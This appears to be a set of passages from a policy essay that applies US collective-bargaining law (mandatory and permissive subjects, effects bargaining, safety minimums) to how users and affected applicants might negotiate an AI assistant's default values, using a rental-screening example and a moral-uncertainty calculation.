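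Experts might also have a fair way to act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Under one such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", they give each theory a weight and pick the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose they give 60% weight to a theory that scores the fuller default at 5 and 40% to one that scores it at −10, while both theories score the narrower default at 0. The fuller default gets 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so they choose the narrower one. With weights of 70% and 30%, the fuller default gets 0.5, so they choose it instead. Someone who disagreed with the experts' weights would have as much reason to object as someone who disagreed with their conclusion.

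Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither method may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against AI monopolies. A choice of models helps users but not applicants. The effects of the default explain applicants' need for a say better than coercion of the user does.

Donahue's *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* argues on different grounds that expert rule denies a people the chance to achieve something moral together. This objection would apply even if the usual ones failed, and it supports leaving important choices to citizens and their governments. It is harder to apply to the customers of one company, who may have only a subscription in common.

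### Subjects open to bargaining

Even people with a right to bargain don't get to bargain about everything. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer and a union must negotiate over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects, and either side may hold out for its position on them until talks deadlock. Other lawful subjects are permissive, meaning one side can raise them but the other can decline to discuss them.

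The Supreme Court drew this line in *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958). The company had refused to sign a contract unless the union let employees vote on the company's last offer before any strike. The Court held that the company couldn't insist on this clause, because it concerned how the union dealt with its own members. The boundary of the bargaining unit is also a permissive subject. By analogy, a developer couldn't require the tenants' union to drop its student members as a condition of discussing screening.

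Employers normally decide how their products are designed. Car workers can demand talks about their pay but not about the shape of the car. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a model's values are part of the product. If organisers copied exactly the American rule on what employers must discuss, developers could refuse to discuss nearly everything in a values document.

A better line would depend on how a decision affects the people bargaining, and some American cases support this. In *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court held that Ford had to bargain over food prices in a factory canteen even though an outside caterer ran it. The workers had few other places to eat, and Ford had some control over the prices. An applicant similarly has little choice about which assistant reads her form, and the developer keeps some control over how deployers use the assistant.

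Another case shows why applicants would need a representative of their own. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Pittsburgh Plate Glass didn't have to bargain with its employees' union over the health benefits of workers who had already retired. They were no longer employees, and an employer must bargain over matters that concern outsiders only if those matters "vitally affect" the employees in the bargaining unit. If only users had bargaining rights, the developer could likewise treat harm to applicants as an outside matter.

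The table applies these rules to the screening example, with effects on the group as the test for mandatory subjects.

| Subject | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant ranks applicants by default | Mandatory | The developer must negotiate but need not agree |
| Whether to stop offering help with letting | Permissive, except for its effects | The developer decides but must discuss, say, how much notice landlords get |
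| Who belongs to the tenants' group | Permissive | Neither side can delay an agreement over it |
| Ranking applicants by race | Illegal | No agreement may include it |

The second row follows *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company could make that decision without bargaining, but had to bargain over its effects on the employees.

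### Whether safety limits should be exempt

Employers must bargain with unions over workplace safety. Statutes set minimum standards, and unions can ask for more but can't trade the minimum away for higher pay. A similar minimum would suit a model's most serious limits, such as a ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon. A group of users might accept weaker limits in return for something it wanted, but the people who would suffer from an attack would have no part in the negotiation.

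Groups could still bargain over a limit's effects. If a ban on dangerous chemistry also blocked ordinary lessons, teachers might ask for a quick way to appeal, or for wider access after proving their identity. The developer would keep the ban and discuss how to make it less disruptive to their teaching.

An exemption for safety would tempt developers to define safety broadly. A company that didn't want to discuss rental screening could call its default a safety rule on the grounds that it protected applicants from discrimination. Under labour law, the Board and the courts would decide the classification, not the employer. A process for AI could exempt a limit only if the developer showed an outside reviewer that relaxing it would risk severe harm to people who had no part in the talks. The screening default would fail that test if applicants took part, because they are the people whom relaxing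 it could harm.
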